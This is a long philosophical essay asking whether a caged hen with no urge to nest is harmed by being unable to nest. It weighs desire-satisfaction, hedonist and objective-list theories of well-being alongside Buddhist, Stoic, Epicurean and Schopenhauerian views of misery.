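# Is a Mind Harmed by Being Unable to Do What It Does Not Want to Do?

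## The argument and the terms it depends on

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it, human or not. It can be negative, as in a life of unbroken agony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the most common view is that a single account of well-being fits every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals. There is a long-running disagreement about whether a being is worse off for being unable to do something it does not want to do. Some argue that it loses nothing, because misery lies in wanting something and not being allowed it. Others reply that a being can be content and still be deprived.

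Both positions turn up in ordinary conversation. In an online discussion of factory farming, one participant granted that the animals' lives might be dull and pointless rather than a constant torment, but added that human slaves may have made the best of their situation too, and that this is no reason to breed slaves who know nothing better. Another participant took up the word "pointless" and imagined a chicken whose daily list of desires was to eat, sit, stand, groom and sleep. Such a bird, he suggested, would not find its days pointless, since it would be doing just what it wanted. The exchange is no evidence about chickens, but the reasoning about this one can be set out in steps:

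1. To be miserable is to want something and not get it.
2. This chicken wants nothing that its cage denies it.
3. So its cage does not make it miserable.
4. Whatever does not make a being miserable does not harm it.
5. So its cage does not harm it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the three premises. The first premise is a thesis about the nature of misery. Another, that the chicken wants nothing more, is a factual claim about chickens. The remaining premise, that only misery harms, often goes unstated, and it is the one that the remark about slaves puts in doubt. It also combines two questions that need separate answers, whether the animal is miserable and whether it is harmed.

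A single activity makes the argument easier to test. Before she lays an egg, a hen will usually look for an enclosed place to settle in, and a bare cage has none. Imagine four hens, alike in health, food and company:

| | Has the urge to nest | Has no urge to nest |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot nest** | Hen A | Hen B |
| **Can nest** | Hen C | Hen D |

Hen C nests. Hen D has a nest box and ignores it. The argument is about Hen B, and we suppose that she really lacks the urge to nest, not that she once had it and gave up.

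### What it is to want something

Whether hen B "does not want" to nest depends on what "want" means, and the word has two senses. Derek Parfit showed this with a remark one friend might make to another while planning an afternoon: "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." The speaker wants them to do what the other friend wants. The remark could be true, but only because "want" has more than one meaning.

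*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) gives the fullest account of the difference between behavioural and experiential desires. A behavioural desire is a disposition to bring something about, whether or not it appeals to the person. Anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it in this sense, and the strength of the desire depends on what the person would choose over what. To have an experiential desire is to feel drawn to something or find it appealing, and the desire is as strong as the attraction. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, in which a man longs to go for a country walk, receives a note from a depressed acquaintance, and goes with a sinking heart to sit with him. The man wanted the visit more than the walk in the behavioural sense, even though the visit didn't appeal to him at all.

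Someone can have a behavioural desire for something that does not appeal to them. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he has no interest in hearing one. It is hard to believe that each radio he switches on makes his life better. Heathwood concludes that only experiential desires bear on well-being. Economists have tended to prefer the behavioural sense, partly because they can infer what someone wants from their choices, but Heathwood points out that making well-being easier to measure does not make a theory true. People who study hens may be tempted to prefer the behavioural sense for the same reason, since how hard a hen works to reach a nest is direct evidence of a behavioural desire, while whether the nest appeals to her takes a further inference.

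Aversion, the opposite of desire, is being against something's being so. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, argues that aversion in the experiential sense is more basic than a desire for the thing to stop. He describes a very simple mind that can perceive what is in front of it but cannot represent anything as absent. When this creature tastes something foul, it is averse to the taste but cannot want it gone, because it cannot think of the taste as gone. In the behavioural sense, aversion does involve a desire for the thing to stop, since a creature disposed to get rid of a taste is thereby disposed to bring about its absence, whatever it can think.

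This matters for hen B, because a hen with no urge to nest might still dislike sitting on bare wire. The cage would then be bad for her in a way that "she does not want to nest" leaves out. In the strongest version of the argument, hen B is neither drawn to a nest nor averse to going without one, in either sense.

### Three claims about unfulfilled desire

Heathwood defines an unfulfilled desire as a state of affairs in which someone wants something to be the case and it is not the case, whatever the person feels. Frustration is the unpleasant feeling an animal or person has when its attempt to get something is blocked. Heathwood gives an example of an unfulfilled desire without frustration. A passenger on a Scottish train overhears a rumour that the company will be handing out free beer. She would love a beer and hopes the rumour is true. It turns out to be false, but she is even-tempered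 and not at all disappointed.

People who defend the argument about the chicken may have any of three claims in mind, each bolder than the last:

- An unfulfilled desire is bad for the one who has it.
- Where a being has no desire to do something, its inability to do it is no misery.
- All misery is unfulfilled desire.

Even if unfulfilled desire is bad, it does not follow that being unable to do what one does not want to do is harmless, since inability might cause harm in other ways. A man who has never wanted to exercise and is confined to bed for a month may become stiff, listless and low from the lack of exercise, still without wanting to exercise. A defender of the argument can answer that he wants to feel better, and that this desire is unfulfilled. That may be so, but the defender has then given up the claim about inability, at least as a claim about the particular activity a being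 cannot do, and now relies on the much broader thesis that all misery is unfulfilled desire.

The larger thesis also does not follow from the claim about inability. Someone could agree that no being was ever made miserable by being unable to do what it did not want to do, and still think that a toothache is a different kind of misery, since a toothache is not an inability to do anything. The creature with the foul taste in its mouth is a clearer case, because it is in a bad state but has no unfulfilled desire in the experiential sense.

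The strongest of these claims does not imply the weakest. Even if all misery is unfulfilled desire, many unfulfilled desires may not be misery and may do no damage, as in the beer example. None of the three claims implies anything about harm unless we add that only misery and unfulfilled desire can harm.

### Two comparisons between the hens

Neither hen A nor hen B can nest, but only hen A has the urge to. Is hen B better off? Heathwood compares two similar cases. In both it is not sunny, but in the first you want it to be and in the second you do not care. He finds it plausible that the first is worse.

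Heathwood uses the pair against Shelly Kagan, who had doubted that an unfulfilled desire is bad in itself. Kagan distinguishes a robust bad, which pulls a life below neutral, from something merely worse than an alternative. Pain is a robust bad, whereas going without a pleasure is worse than having it but need not be bad in itself. On Kagan's view, a person who wants something and does not get it only misses a good. Heathwood replies that not caring about the sun is neutral, so if wanting it in vain is worse than not caring, wanting it in vain must be below neutral.

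He does not think this settles what the bad thing is. A person who wants sun will probably also be averse to the cloud, and he tentatively concludes that the harm comes from the aversion. Either way, hen B is better off than hen A, provided hen A dislikes her situation, as a hen with a blocked urge presumably would.

That comparison does not cover hen C, who has the urge and a nest to satisfy it, because it is not sunny in either of Heathwood's cases. We can score the hens' welfare, with zero as neutral. If A is at −5, B at 0 and C at +5, B is better off than A and worse off than C. If C is instead at 0, B is still better off than A but no worse off than C. A and B have the same scores in both assignments, so we cannot work out C's score from theirs.

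But the fact that B is better off than A does not show that B is no worse off than C, and it is easy to move from one claim to the other without noticing. Someone might argue that hen B is lucky not to have the urge, since it would only torment her, and so she is missing nothing. The reason given compares her with hen A, but the conclusion compares her with hen C. The argument therefore also needs the premise that having a desire and satisfying it is no better than never having the desire. Some philosophers accept that premise, but it is a substantial claim, and hen A's misery is no evidence for it.

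The slide is tempting partly because of what people take as fixed. If a farmer will keep bare cages whatever happens, the choice is between hens like A and hens like B, so A is the right comparison. A farmer who could put in nest boxes can have hens like C. Hen D has a box and no interest in it. She differs from hen B only in what she is able to do, so comparing the two tests whether the inability matters by itself. Comparing B with C cannot test this, because they also differ in whether they have the urge.

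### Misery, deprivation and harm

Misery here means a condition that feels bad. It includes more than pain. Heathwood mentions nausea, dizziness and an itch that one cannot scratch, which are usually unpleasant without being painful. Being miserable is one way of being badly off, and part of the dispute is whether it is the only way.

Deprivation is the lack of something that would have made the subject's life go better, whether or not the subject feels the lack. Death is the usual example. A woman who dies suddenly at twenty has no bad experience of being dead, and if her death is bad for her, it is because she loses the years she would have had. Hen B could likewise be deprived without feeling that anything is wrong. But anyone who calls her deprived has to show that nesting, or wanting to nest and doing so, would have made her life better.

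Comparative harm is being made worse off than one would otherwise have been. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh distinguishes this counterfactual account, the more prominent one, from a temporal account, on which a being is harmed only if it is worse off than it was before. If hen B has lacked both urge and nest since she hatched, that lack is not a comparative harm on the temporal account, because she was never better off in that respect. Unruh rejects the counterfactual account and proposes combining the temporal one with a non-comparative account, on which a state can be a harm because it is bad in itself.

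On the counterfactual account, whether hen B is harmed depends on how she would otherwise have fared, and there are several possible comparisons. To judge whether the cage harms her, we compare her with hen D, who lacks the urge but has a nest. To judge whether the breeder harmed her by removing the urge, given that she would have been caged anyway, we compare her with hen A. If a single company removed the urge and caged her, and could have done neither, we compare her with hen C. All three comparisons assume that she would still have existed. The question "Is hen B harmed?" may therefore have three answers, and two people who give different answers may not be disagreeing.

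Critics also object that the counterfactual account counts too many things as harm. If Batman could give Robin a set of golf clubs but doesn't, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. So showing that a hen would have been better off with something may not be enough to show that whoever withheld it harmed her.

### Three theories of well-being

Which hen is better off depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually follow Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) in sorting the answers into three groups.

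Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure and pain by how long they last and how intense they are. For a hedonist, something that never changes how a life feels from the inside cannot make that life better or worse.

Desire theorists hold that what is good for someone is getting what they want. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* states the simplest form of the theory, which adds that not getting what one wants is bad in itself. Most of the theory's defenders think it is worse the stronger the desire. One of Parfit's examples shows how the theory differs from hedonism. A man strongly wants not to be deceived by other people, and is deceived without ever finding out. His experience is the same as if they had been honest, but his desire is unfulfilled, so on a desire theory his life has gone worse.

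Desire theorists disagree about which of a subject's possible desires count. Parfit thinks that a desire theory should consider both the desires a person actually has and those they would have had in the other lives open to them. He can then say that another life would have been better for someone, even if they are always glad of the one they chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, arguing that something a person would want only if they knew more does not benefit them now, because getting it satisfies no desire they have. It adds that a theory on which it did benefit them would really belong to the third family.

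The third family consists of objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and having children. His examples of bads include being deceived and being deprived of liberty or dignity. Some theorists, influenced by Aristotle, explain the list by saying that its items perfect the nature of the being that has them, while others offer no single explanation. The most common complaint is that such a list can include things the subject doesn't care about. Peter Railton thought that a conception of someone's good would be alienated if that good might fail to engage the person at all. Hybrid theorists accept the complaint and keep the list, but count an item only when the subject also enjoys or wants it.

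## The view that all misery comes from unfulfilled desire

The first premise of the argument about the caged hen is that to be miserable is to want something and not get it. Long before this argument, Buddhist, Epicurean and Stoic teachers traced misery to desire, and philosophers still defend versions of the idea. Some hold that desire causes misery, as smoking causes lung cancer, while others hold that misery consists in unfulfilled desire.

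The difference matters for hen B, who cannot nest and has no urge to. If misery consists in unfulfilled desire, a hen with no unfulfilled desires cannot be miserable. If desire only causes misery, we also need to know whether it is the only cause and whether its effects can outlast it. A man who has lost all taste for alcohol may still have liver disease from drinking, and a being might likewise be miserable now because of something it wanted long ago.

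### Craving in the Buddha's discourses

Access to Insight's *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, a translation of the Buddha's first discourse, lists not getting what one wants as one of several forms of suffering. The others include birth, ageing, sickness, death, grief, despair, being with what one loathes and being apart from what one loves. The Buddha then names craving as the origin of suffering, and distinguishes craving for sensual pleasures, for being and for non-being.

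The Buddha is making a claim about what causes suffering. If he had meant that suffering consists only of not getting what one wants, he would not have needed to list aging, illness and the other items as well. He also says that craving produces "renewal of being", so its effects extend across lives. Someone reborn because of past craving will age and fall ill, whatever they want now. Even if Hen B does not crave a nest, on this account she was still born and will still fall ill and die.

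*To Gandhabhaka* makes a bolder causal claim. A village headman asks the Buddha how suffering arises. The Buddha asks whether there are people in the town whose murder, imprisonment, fining or censure would make him grieve, and whether there are others whose misfortunes would not. The headman says there are both, and explains that he feels "desire-passion" only for the people he would grieve for. The Buddha then invites him to infer that all his suffering, past and future, has desire as its root. Comparing the two groups gives good evidence that attachment is one cause of grief. The inference to all suffering goes well beyond that evidence, because a toothache would hurt the headman however little he cared about his neighbours.

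Buddhist writers also distinguish craving from desire in general. The Pali word for craving is *taṇhā*, while *chanda* covers desire more broadly. In *Kosambi Unnabha Sutta*, Tan describes *chanda* as neutral in itself, wholesome or unwholesome depending on its motive. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the Buddha's disciple Ānanda says that the aim of the holy life is to abandon desire, and then lists desire among the means of doing so. His visitor objects that nobody could use desire to abandon desire. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the monastery, and whether that desire went away once he arrived. The puzzle is partly verbal. A translator's note in another edition of the *Samyutta Nikaya*, the collection that contains this discourse, explains that the desire to be abandoned is *chanda* in the sense of craving.

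Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, calls it an oversimplification to say that Buddhism seeks an end to all desire. He also reviews a modern dispute over the visitor's objection. A. L. Herman argued that people who desire to stop desiring have swapped one desire for another. Wayne Alt replied, much as Ānanda had, that the desire to end desire disappears once it is fulfilled. John Visvader thought this naïve, because eliminating particular desires achieves little while the "desiring mind" that produces them remains.

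If Visvader is right about the Buddhist position, it gives little support to the idea of helping hens by removing their urges one at a time. A hen without the urge to nest still craves food and safety. Also, Ānanda's ideal monk lost his desire by reaching, through knowledge, what he was aiming for, whereas hen B never wanted a nest. The discourses give no reason to think the two are in the same condition.

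### Epicurus and Epictetus on which wants to keep

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and natural desires into necessary and merely natural ones. Some necessary desires are necessary for happiness, some for ridding the body of uneasiness, and some for staying alive.

Epicurus's sorting of desires helps people see which ones they could do without. He thinks the goal of life is freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the soul, and that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. Once the pain of hunger has gone, plain food gives as much pleasure as an expensive meal. Someone who longs for a banquet can therefore end the trouble by no longer wanting one. A starving man would gain much less by no longer wanting food, because his body would still be in pain.

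Epicurus calls all pain an evil and treats needless wanting as one avoidable source of it, so he does not think that misery consists in unfulfilled desire. But his claim that good and evil imply awareness supports another premise that the argument about the hen requires, that only misery harms. He concludes from this claim that death is nothing to us, and it would also rule out any harm to hen B that she never feels.

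In *The Handbook*, the Stoic teacher Epictetus advises readers not to demand that events happen as they wish, but to "wish them to happen as they do happen". A person can get rid of an unfulfilled desire by changing the world, dropping the desire, or coming to want what is already so. Epictetus recommends the third. He gives the example of a trip to the public baths, where people splash, push, swear and steal. Someone who wants only to bathe will probably come home annoyed. Epictetus suggests also wanting to keep one's mind "conformable to nature", which one can do however the other bathers behave.

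Epictetus attributes much distress to beliefs. He writes that people are disturbed by their notions of things rather than by the things themselves, and that death cannot be terrible in itself, or Socrates would have found it so. This too is a claim about causes, and it concerns creatures who can revise their opinions, which a hen cannot do. If a hen's distress at a blocked urge does not depend on an opinion about cages, Epictetus has not explained it.

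### From cause to definition

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, went further and identified suffering with the blocking of desire, rather than treating it as a result. He believed that the inner nature of everything is a striving, which he called will. He called it suffering when an obstacle comes between the will and its temporary aim, and satisfaction, well-being or happiness when the will attains that aim. He also thought that all willing begins in need, and so in pain, and that each satisfaction is only the start of a new striving.

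The definition also covers more than misery, since Schopenhauer applies it to unconscious nature, including plants, which he grants feel no pain. Suffering in this sense can go unfelt, so it is closer to what Heathwood means by an unfulfilled desire.

In *Tranquilism* (2017), Lukas Gloor evaluates only conscious states. Drawing on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas, he holds that a moment of experience is "as good as it can be" for an individual if and only if she has no craving for change. He defines a craving as "a consciously experienced need to change something about the current experience". For example, a smoker may crave the rush of a cigarette, and a walker in tight shoes may crave an end to the pressure. On this view, a state of consciousness is bad if and only if it contains a craving, and stronger cravings make it worse.

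Most unfulfilled desires are not cravings. Gloor sets aside preferences, which people have even when unconscious, and desires based on reflection, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's goals. Someone can want a degree for years without being miserable about it. He also thinks it makes no difference whether people get what they crave. A man at work who longs to be at the beach may start enjoying a conversation with a colleague and forget about the beach. He is still not there, but this no longer bothers him. Gloor concludes that a craving is bad because there is a need at all, not because that need goes unfulfilled. On his view, "misery is unfulfilled desire" is slightly off, because misery is a certain kind of desire, one that always involves rejecting the present experience.

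To test this view against hedonism, Gloor imagines someone half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning who learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is available nearby. They would have to walk through the cold for a minute, and after two hours of pleasure they would go back to sleep and forget everything. Gloor thinks it perfectly acceptable to stay in bed. Many readers will agree, but the example does not isolate the point well, because the cold and the forgetting are reasons to stay even for someone who thinks the sleeper is missing something good.

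Gloor applies tranquilism only to the value of experiences and allows that other things, such as achieving one's goals, may also matter. Someone could therefore accept his account of misery and still think a contented hen was badly off.

### What a person in pain wants

On the philosopher Michael Brady's account, suffering involves desire, even when its source is a toothache. He holds that a subject suffers when and only when she has an unpleasant experience and an occurrent desire, meaning one active in her mind at the time, that this experience not be occurring. The unpleasant experience itself consists of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring. A review of Brady's 2018 book *Suffering and Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out an unusual feature of this account, which is that only the combination of sensation and desire is unpleasant, not the sensation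 alone.

Suppose that a woman has a throbbing tooth. Brady's account builds up her suffering in stages:

| What she has | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| The throbbing | A sensation |
| The throbbing, and a desire that it not be occurring | An unpleasant experience |
| All of that, and an occurrent desire that the unpleasant experience not be occurring | Suffering |

The stages don't always occur together, so a person can have an unpleasant experience without suffering. For example, a runner near the end of a race might want the burning in her legs to be gone but not want to be rid of the whole unpleasant experience, which is part of what she came for.

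The two desires that make the toothache a case of suffering are about what the woman is feeling, not about doing anything. No doubt she also wants to see a dentist and to chew on that side, but the tooth would hurt just as much if there were no dentists and she had no appetite. A defender can appeal to these two desires, as to the bedridden man's wish to feel better, to keep the thesis that all misery is unfulfilled desire, but must then give up the inference from "she does not want to nest" to "she is not miserable".

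Gloor points to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report that they feel pain but that it does not bother them. If the reports are accurate, the sensation of pain is not enough for misery, but it does not follow that what is missing is a desire for the pain to stop. A hedonist can say that pain in asymbolia lacks its usual unpleasantness, and that the rest of us want our pains to stop because they feel bad. Brady instead takes the desire to be part of what makes the pain feel bad. As long as the unpleasantness and the desire come and go together, such cases fit both explanations equally well.

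Brady's second condition may also be too demanding for many animals, since it requires a desire about an experience that already contains a desire. Brady counts wanting a sensation to stop as a first-order desire, and says the question about young children and animals is whether they can have second-order attitudes. If hens cannot, they never suffer in his sense, but they could still have unpleasant experiences, which is enough for misery. Heathwood's simple creature, which has a foul taste in its mouth but cannot want it gone, might not meet even the first condition.

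### Stones, corpses and leaky jars

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that the right way to live is to let one's desires grow as strong as possible and to satisfy them. Socrates asks whether people are then wrong to say that those who want nothing are happy. Callicles says they are wrong, because otherwise stones and corpses would be extremely happy.

Socrates answers with parables. In one, two men keep jars of wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to come by. One man's jars are sound, so he fills them and thinks no more about it, while the other's leak, so he must refill them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Socrates thinks the man with the sound jars is happier. Callicles replies that a man whose jars are full has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in. Socrates points out that a large inflow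 needs large holes. He asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching all his life, and Callicles says that he could.

Callicles' remark about stones shows that wanting nothing is not enough for happiness. It does not refute the claim that all misery comes from unfulfilled desire, since a stone is not miserable either. The remark counts against anyone who concludes that a hen is doing well just because it is not miserable, an inference that is common in discussions of contented animals.

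Socrates' parable of the jars makes it plausible that satisfaction is better than an endless, urgent need to refill. But the man with the sound jars went to some trouble to get his wine, honey and milk, and now he has them and is at ease. Among the four hens, he is most like hen C, who has the urge to nest and a nest to use. The man with the leaky jars has something of hen A's distress, although he can at least keep refilling them. Hen B is like someone with no jars at all. The parable compares only full jars with leaking ones, so it gives no reason to think that having no jar is as good as having a full one.

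Socrates later gets Callicles to admit that "all want and desire is painful". This is as close as the two come to the view that desire is misery, but Socrates uses it to argue that enjoyment is not the same thing as faring well, because a thirsty man who drinks feels pain and enjoyment at once, while nobody can fare well and badly at once. Callicles had considered only hunger and thirst, which are uncomfortable bodily states. People planning a holiday also want something they do not yet have, and they often enjoy the planning. Gloor discusses this case and replies that the planner is not craving anything, because she already feels good and has no need to change how she feels. That seems right, but it means giving up the claim that all desire is painful and defending a claim about cravings instead.

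The comparison with stones is a bigger problem for modern holders of the view than it was for Socrates. Gloor's definition covers only experiences, so strictly it doesn't apply to a stone. But he thinks a straightforward extension of it would place unconsciousness among the best states, since nothing about it is a problem for anyone. Epicurus can give the more moderate answer that if good and evil imply awareness, a corpse is neither well off nor badly off.

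### Boredom

Schopenhauer recognized a difficulty with his view that suffering is the blocking of the will: it implies that people with nothing left to want should be at peace. He thought that they face "a terrible void" instead, and that life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. He considered boredom a serious evil. He wrote that the strict prisons of Philadelphia used solitary confinement and idleness as a punishment, and that prisoners found it so terrible that some killed themselves.

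If bored people want nothing, boredom is a misery without an unfulfilled desire. One could reply that they do want something, though they may not be able to say what. Schopenhauer's description of boredom supports this reply. He says that bored people look for diversion, try to kill time, and seek out the company of people they do not much like. Gloor also lists boredom among the everyday things that bother us. A prisoner might not want a book, a walk or a game of cards, and still badly want to be interested in something.

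This defence is reasonable, but, as with the toothache, it means that a hen might still be bored even if she wants to do none of the things her cage prevents.

Gloor defends tranquilism in a similar way against the example of depression, in which people may lose all drive to change anything. He replies that they still urgently want to feel different, because otherwise we would not call the feeling bad. If that is true by definition, no case of apathy could count against the view. But then an animal's apathy would also be no evidence that it lacks cravings, and an observer who sees no sign of wanting would need some other way to find out how the animal feels.

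Schopenhauer also describes a state without desire that is not boring. He thought that when people delight in something beautiful, their willing stops for a while and they become disinterested spectators. He called this the purest joy in life, though he believed that few people were capable of it. So by his own account the absence of desire can feel like a void or like joy, and we cannot infer what hen B's days are like from her lack of desire to nest.

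### Grief

At first, grief seems to fit the view better, because the bereaved want someone back and cannot have them. Access to Insight's translation of the first discourse lists grief as suffering in its own right, although a note in dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya* says that most versions of the discourse lack those words. A fuller example is the headman who questioned the Buddha, whose son Ciravāsi lives far away. Each morning the headman sends a man to find out how Ciravāsi is, and he is extremely worried until the man returns. He says that if his son were killed, his very life would be altered. The Buddha takes this as further proof that suffering is rooted in desire.

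This is convincing as a claim about causes, since the headman would not worry about a son he did not love. It is harder to say that his misery consists in an unfulfilled desire. If Ciravāsi is well this morning, the headman's desire for his son to be well is fulfilled, yet he is miserable until the messenger gets back. If Ciravāsi died in the night, that desire is unfulfilled, but until the news arrives his father feels no worse than on any other morning. His misery depends on what he fears and believes. A defender can reply that the headman also wants to be sure his son is well, and that he lacks certainty in both cases. That may be true, but here again the defender has started from the misery and then looked for a desire to match it.

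Epictetus tries to prevent grief by preparing people for loss. He advises those who are fond of a ceramic cup to remind themselves that it could break, and those who kiss a wife or child to say that they are kissing a human being, so that they will not be disturbed if either dies. He does not ask them to stop being fond of anyone. If the exercise works, affection produces grief only when combined with a demand that the loved one not die.

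Grief also raises the question of what a suffering person's desire is about. On Brady's definition, a bereaved father suffers because he wants an unpleasant experience not to be occurring. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen objects that this focuses too much on the sufferer's own states. The father's attention is on his son, and he might refuse a pill that would take away the grief, because it would not bring his son back. Kauppinen proposes that people suffer when what has happened to them makes their whole situation appear worse to them. He denies that suffering requires a desire to be rid of an experience, but he still gives desire a role, because he thinks sufferers see their situation as calling for change and feel a desire for that change.

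The philosopher Jennifer Corns leaves desire out of her definition of suffering. She defines it as a significant disruption of someone's agency, roughly their capacity to direct what they do. On her account, a depressed man who has lost the drive to do anything could be suffering because of that loss, even if he had stopped wanting to feel better.

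## The view that where there is no desire there is no harm

The argument about the chicken needs the premise that only misery harms. Someone who rejects that premise can still defend the conclusion with a desire theory, on which an unfulfilled desire can be bad for someone who is not miserable. Parfit's man who never discovers a deception is an example. If he had not cared about being deceived, the deception would not in itself have been bad for him. Similarly, a missing nest could be bad for hen A, who has the urge to nest, but not for hen B, who has none.

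Desire theorists disagree about how far this defence goes. They dispute whether an unfulfilled desire is bad in itself or only the lack of something good, and whether having and satisfying a desire is any better than never having it.

### Wanting in vain and not caring

Heathwood writes D(X) to mean that someone wants X. If X is sunshine, his cloudy day when you want sun is D(X) and not-X, and his cloudy day when you do not care is not-D(X) and not-X. If X is nesting, hen A is D(X) and not-X, and hen B is not-D(X) and not-X. Hen C, who wants to nest and can, is D(X) and X. Hen D, who ignores her nest box, is not-D(X) and X.

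In *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Kelley quotes one of Kagan's arguments that someone who wants X in vain has only missed a good. Kagan considers a person who does not want X, although X obtains. This person also misses the benefit of a satisfied desire, but is clearly not below neutral as a result. Kagan sees no reason to treat someone who wants X in vain any differently. In the hen example, hen D has a nest without the urge and hen A has the urge without a nest, so each lacks one of the two things that make up hen C's good. If hen D is not below neutral, it is not obvious why hen A should be.

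Kagan compares wanting X in vain with wanting X and getting it, but not with being indifferent to X and not getting it. Heathwood's reply depends on this second comparison. Heathwood argues that wanting sun in vain is worse than the neutral state of not caring.

Kagan could deny that wanting sun in vain is worse, and assign both days a value of zero. Kelley offers a reason against this. If you want something to happen, it matters to you whether it does. You would try to bring it about if you could, and you would be delighted to learn that it had happened. Hen A, unlike hen D, therefore lacks something that matters to her.

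Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, raises another problem for the idea that unfulfilled desires are only missing goods. He imagines Ryan, who wants to write a novel, have a successful marriage and be healthy. Ryan never gets past the first chapter, his partner leaves him, and he has chronic pain. If unfulfilled desires are only missing goods and nothing else is good or bad, Ryan's well-being is at zero. Further failures would not lower it, though getting some trivial thing he wanted would raise it.

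This is hard to believe, but Ryan's pain may account for part of our reaction, since a hedonist would put his well-being below zero for that alone. Mathison also describes Hannah, who longs for children and learns that she cannot conceive. He thinks she is worse off than if she had never wanted them. But Hannah is also distressed, so her case does not separate the unfulfilled desire from how she feels about it.

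### Attraction and aversion

Hannah's situation might be bad for her because she wants children, or because she hates being childless. These usually go together, but Heathwood describes a simple creature that is averse to a foul taste and yet unable to want it gone. He argues that if tasting something it likes is good for this creature, tasting something it is averse to must be bad for it. So on a desire theory, unfulfilled desire cannot be the only thing that is bad for someone. It could still be bad in addition to getting what one is averse to, and to test this he needs a case of desire without aversion.

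Heathwood considers a train passenger who hopes for free beer but does not mind going without. He admits that, at first, wanting the beer and not getting it seems worse for her than having no interest in it, which suggests that the unfulfilled desire is bad in itself. But people rarely want something without minding its absence, so he suspects that we imagine her as having some aversion to going without.

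He supports this with the reverse of the beer example. Sometimes he feels the tag of his shirt on his neck and dislikes it. When he does not feel it, he is still averse to the possibility of feeling it, but he does not regard the absence of the feeling as good. He thinks it is clear that he is then no better off than if he did not care about the tag. If avoiding what one is averse to is not good in itself, it would be surprising if missing what one is attracted to were bad in itself.

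Heathwood tentatively concludes that, for a desire theory, only getting what one is averse to is bad in itself, rather than because of what it leads to. He adds that counting both the unfulfilled wish for sun and the aversion to cloud would count one misfortune twice. If only getting what one is averse to is bad in itself, the passenger has merely missed a good, as Kagan would say.

Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, reaches a similar view by a different route. He strongly desires not to be covered in ants, but normally takes it for granted that he isn't. He would also love to be on television, but isn't upset that he probably never will be. He scores each desire against indifference, which he puts at zero:

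| | Satisfied | Unfulfilled | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| Desire to be on television | +5 | −1 | 0 |

Pallies concludes that most desires mix two attitudes, attraction and aversion, in different proportions. It is good to get what we are attracted to and bad to get what we are averse to. The strength of a desire alone cannot determine both how good it is to satisfy it and how bad it is to leave it unfulfilled. If it did, and the desire to be on television were stronger than the desire not to be covered in ants, then failing to get on television would be worse than being covered in ants. If the desire to avoid the ants were stronger, avoiding them would be better than being on television. Neither consequence is true. And if avoiding what we are averse to were itself good, people could improve their lives by dreading remote disasters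 that then failed to happen.

Pallies suggests that an unfulfilled desire to be on television can do little harm even when it is vivid rather than idle. He imagines passing a shop window where a television shows a live picture of the street, and briefly believing that he is being broadcast. At that moment he vividly desires to be on television, and he isn't. But if he laughs at his mistake and walks on, he does not seem significantly worse off than if he had never cared about television.

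Kelley's argument for the aversion view starts from Railton's complaint against theories on which someone's good might fail to engage them at all. Desire theorists who accept this complaint, he thinks, should also accept its negative counterpart, that nothing is basically bad for someone who has no negative attitude towards it. He describes Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but realises that he lacks the ability. If this does not bother Jason at all, it is hard to see how it could be bad for him, though Kelley grants that Jason misses out on the benefit of becoming one.

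Mathison makes a related point about advice. Susan, a brilliant scientist, enjoys the thought of winning a Nobel Prize this year and would not be troubled by not winning. If every unfulfilled desire is bad, her friends should urge her to give up this hope, since she will almost certainly not win, but that seems like poor advice.

Kagan also objects to the aversion view. If desire and aversion are separate attitudes, someone could have both towards the same feature of the same thing, which would then be both good and bad for them in itself. Pallies doesn't find this troubling. He imagines a long car ride with an old school friend he no longer has much in common with. He is both attracted to the ride and averse to it, and he finds it plausible that it is both good and bad for him. Kelley adds that something can be good in one way and bad in another without being both good and bad overall. Kagan's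 problem may also arise without aversion, since people can want something to happen and also want it not to happen.

If Kelley is right, going without a nest is not bad in itself for hen B, because she is not averse to it. But his principle concerns only what is bad in itself, so it leaves open whether hen B, like Jason, is missing something that would have been better for her.

### If desire is only a disposition to act

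The dispute between desire and aversion disappears on the behavioural account of desire, because an aversion to a smell already involves a desire for it to stop. While the smell lasts, having an unfulfilled desire and getting what one is averse to are the same state under two descriptions. Economists who infer desires from choices therefore do not need to decide whether the unfulfilled desire or getting what one is averse to is bad.

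The philosopher Wayne Sumner thought that the distinction between desire and aversion made no difference to a desire theory. Wanting it not to rain this afternoon, being averse to rain this afternoon, and wanting a dry afternoon all seemed equivalent to him. Pallies replies that a person who dreads cloudy weather and one who is delighted at the prospect of clear skies have different attitudes, even though a clear sky suits them both. Kelley thinks the two may differ even in the behavioural sense. He borrows an example from Timothy Schroeder in which you are waiting for Adam. If you want him to be on time, you will be delighted when he arrives, but if you are averse to his being late, you will be relieved.

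It is harder to tell delight from relief in hens. A hen that hurries to a nest box may be attracted to it, averse to being without it, or both, and her hurrying does not show which.

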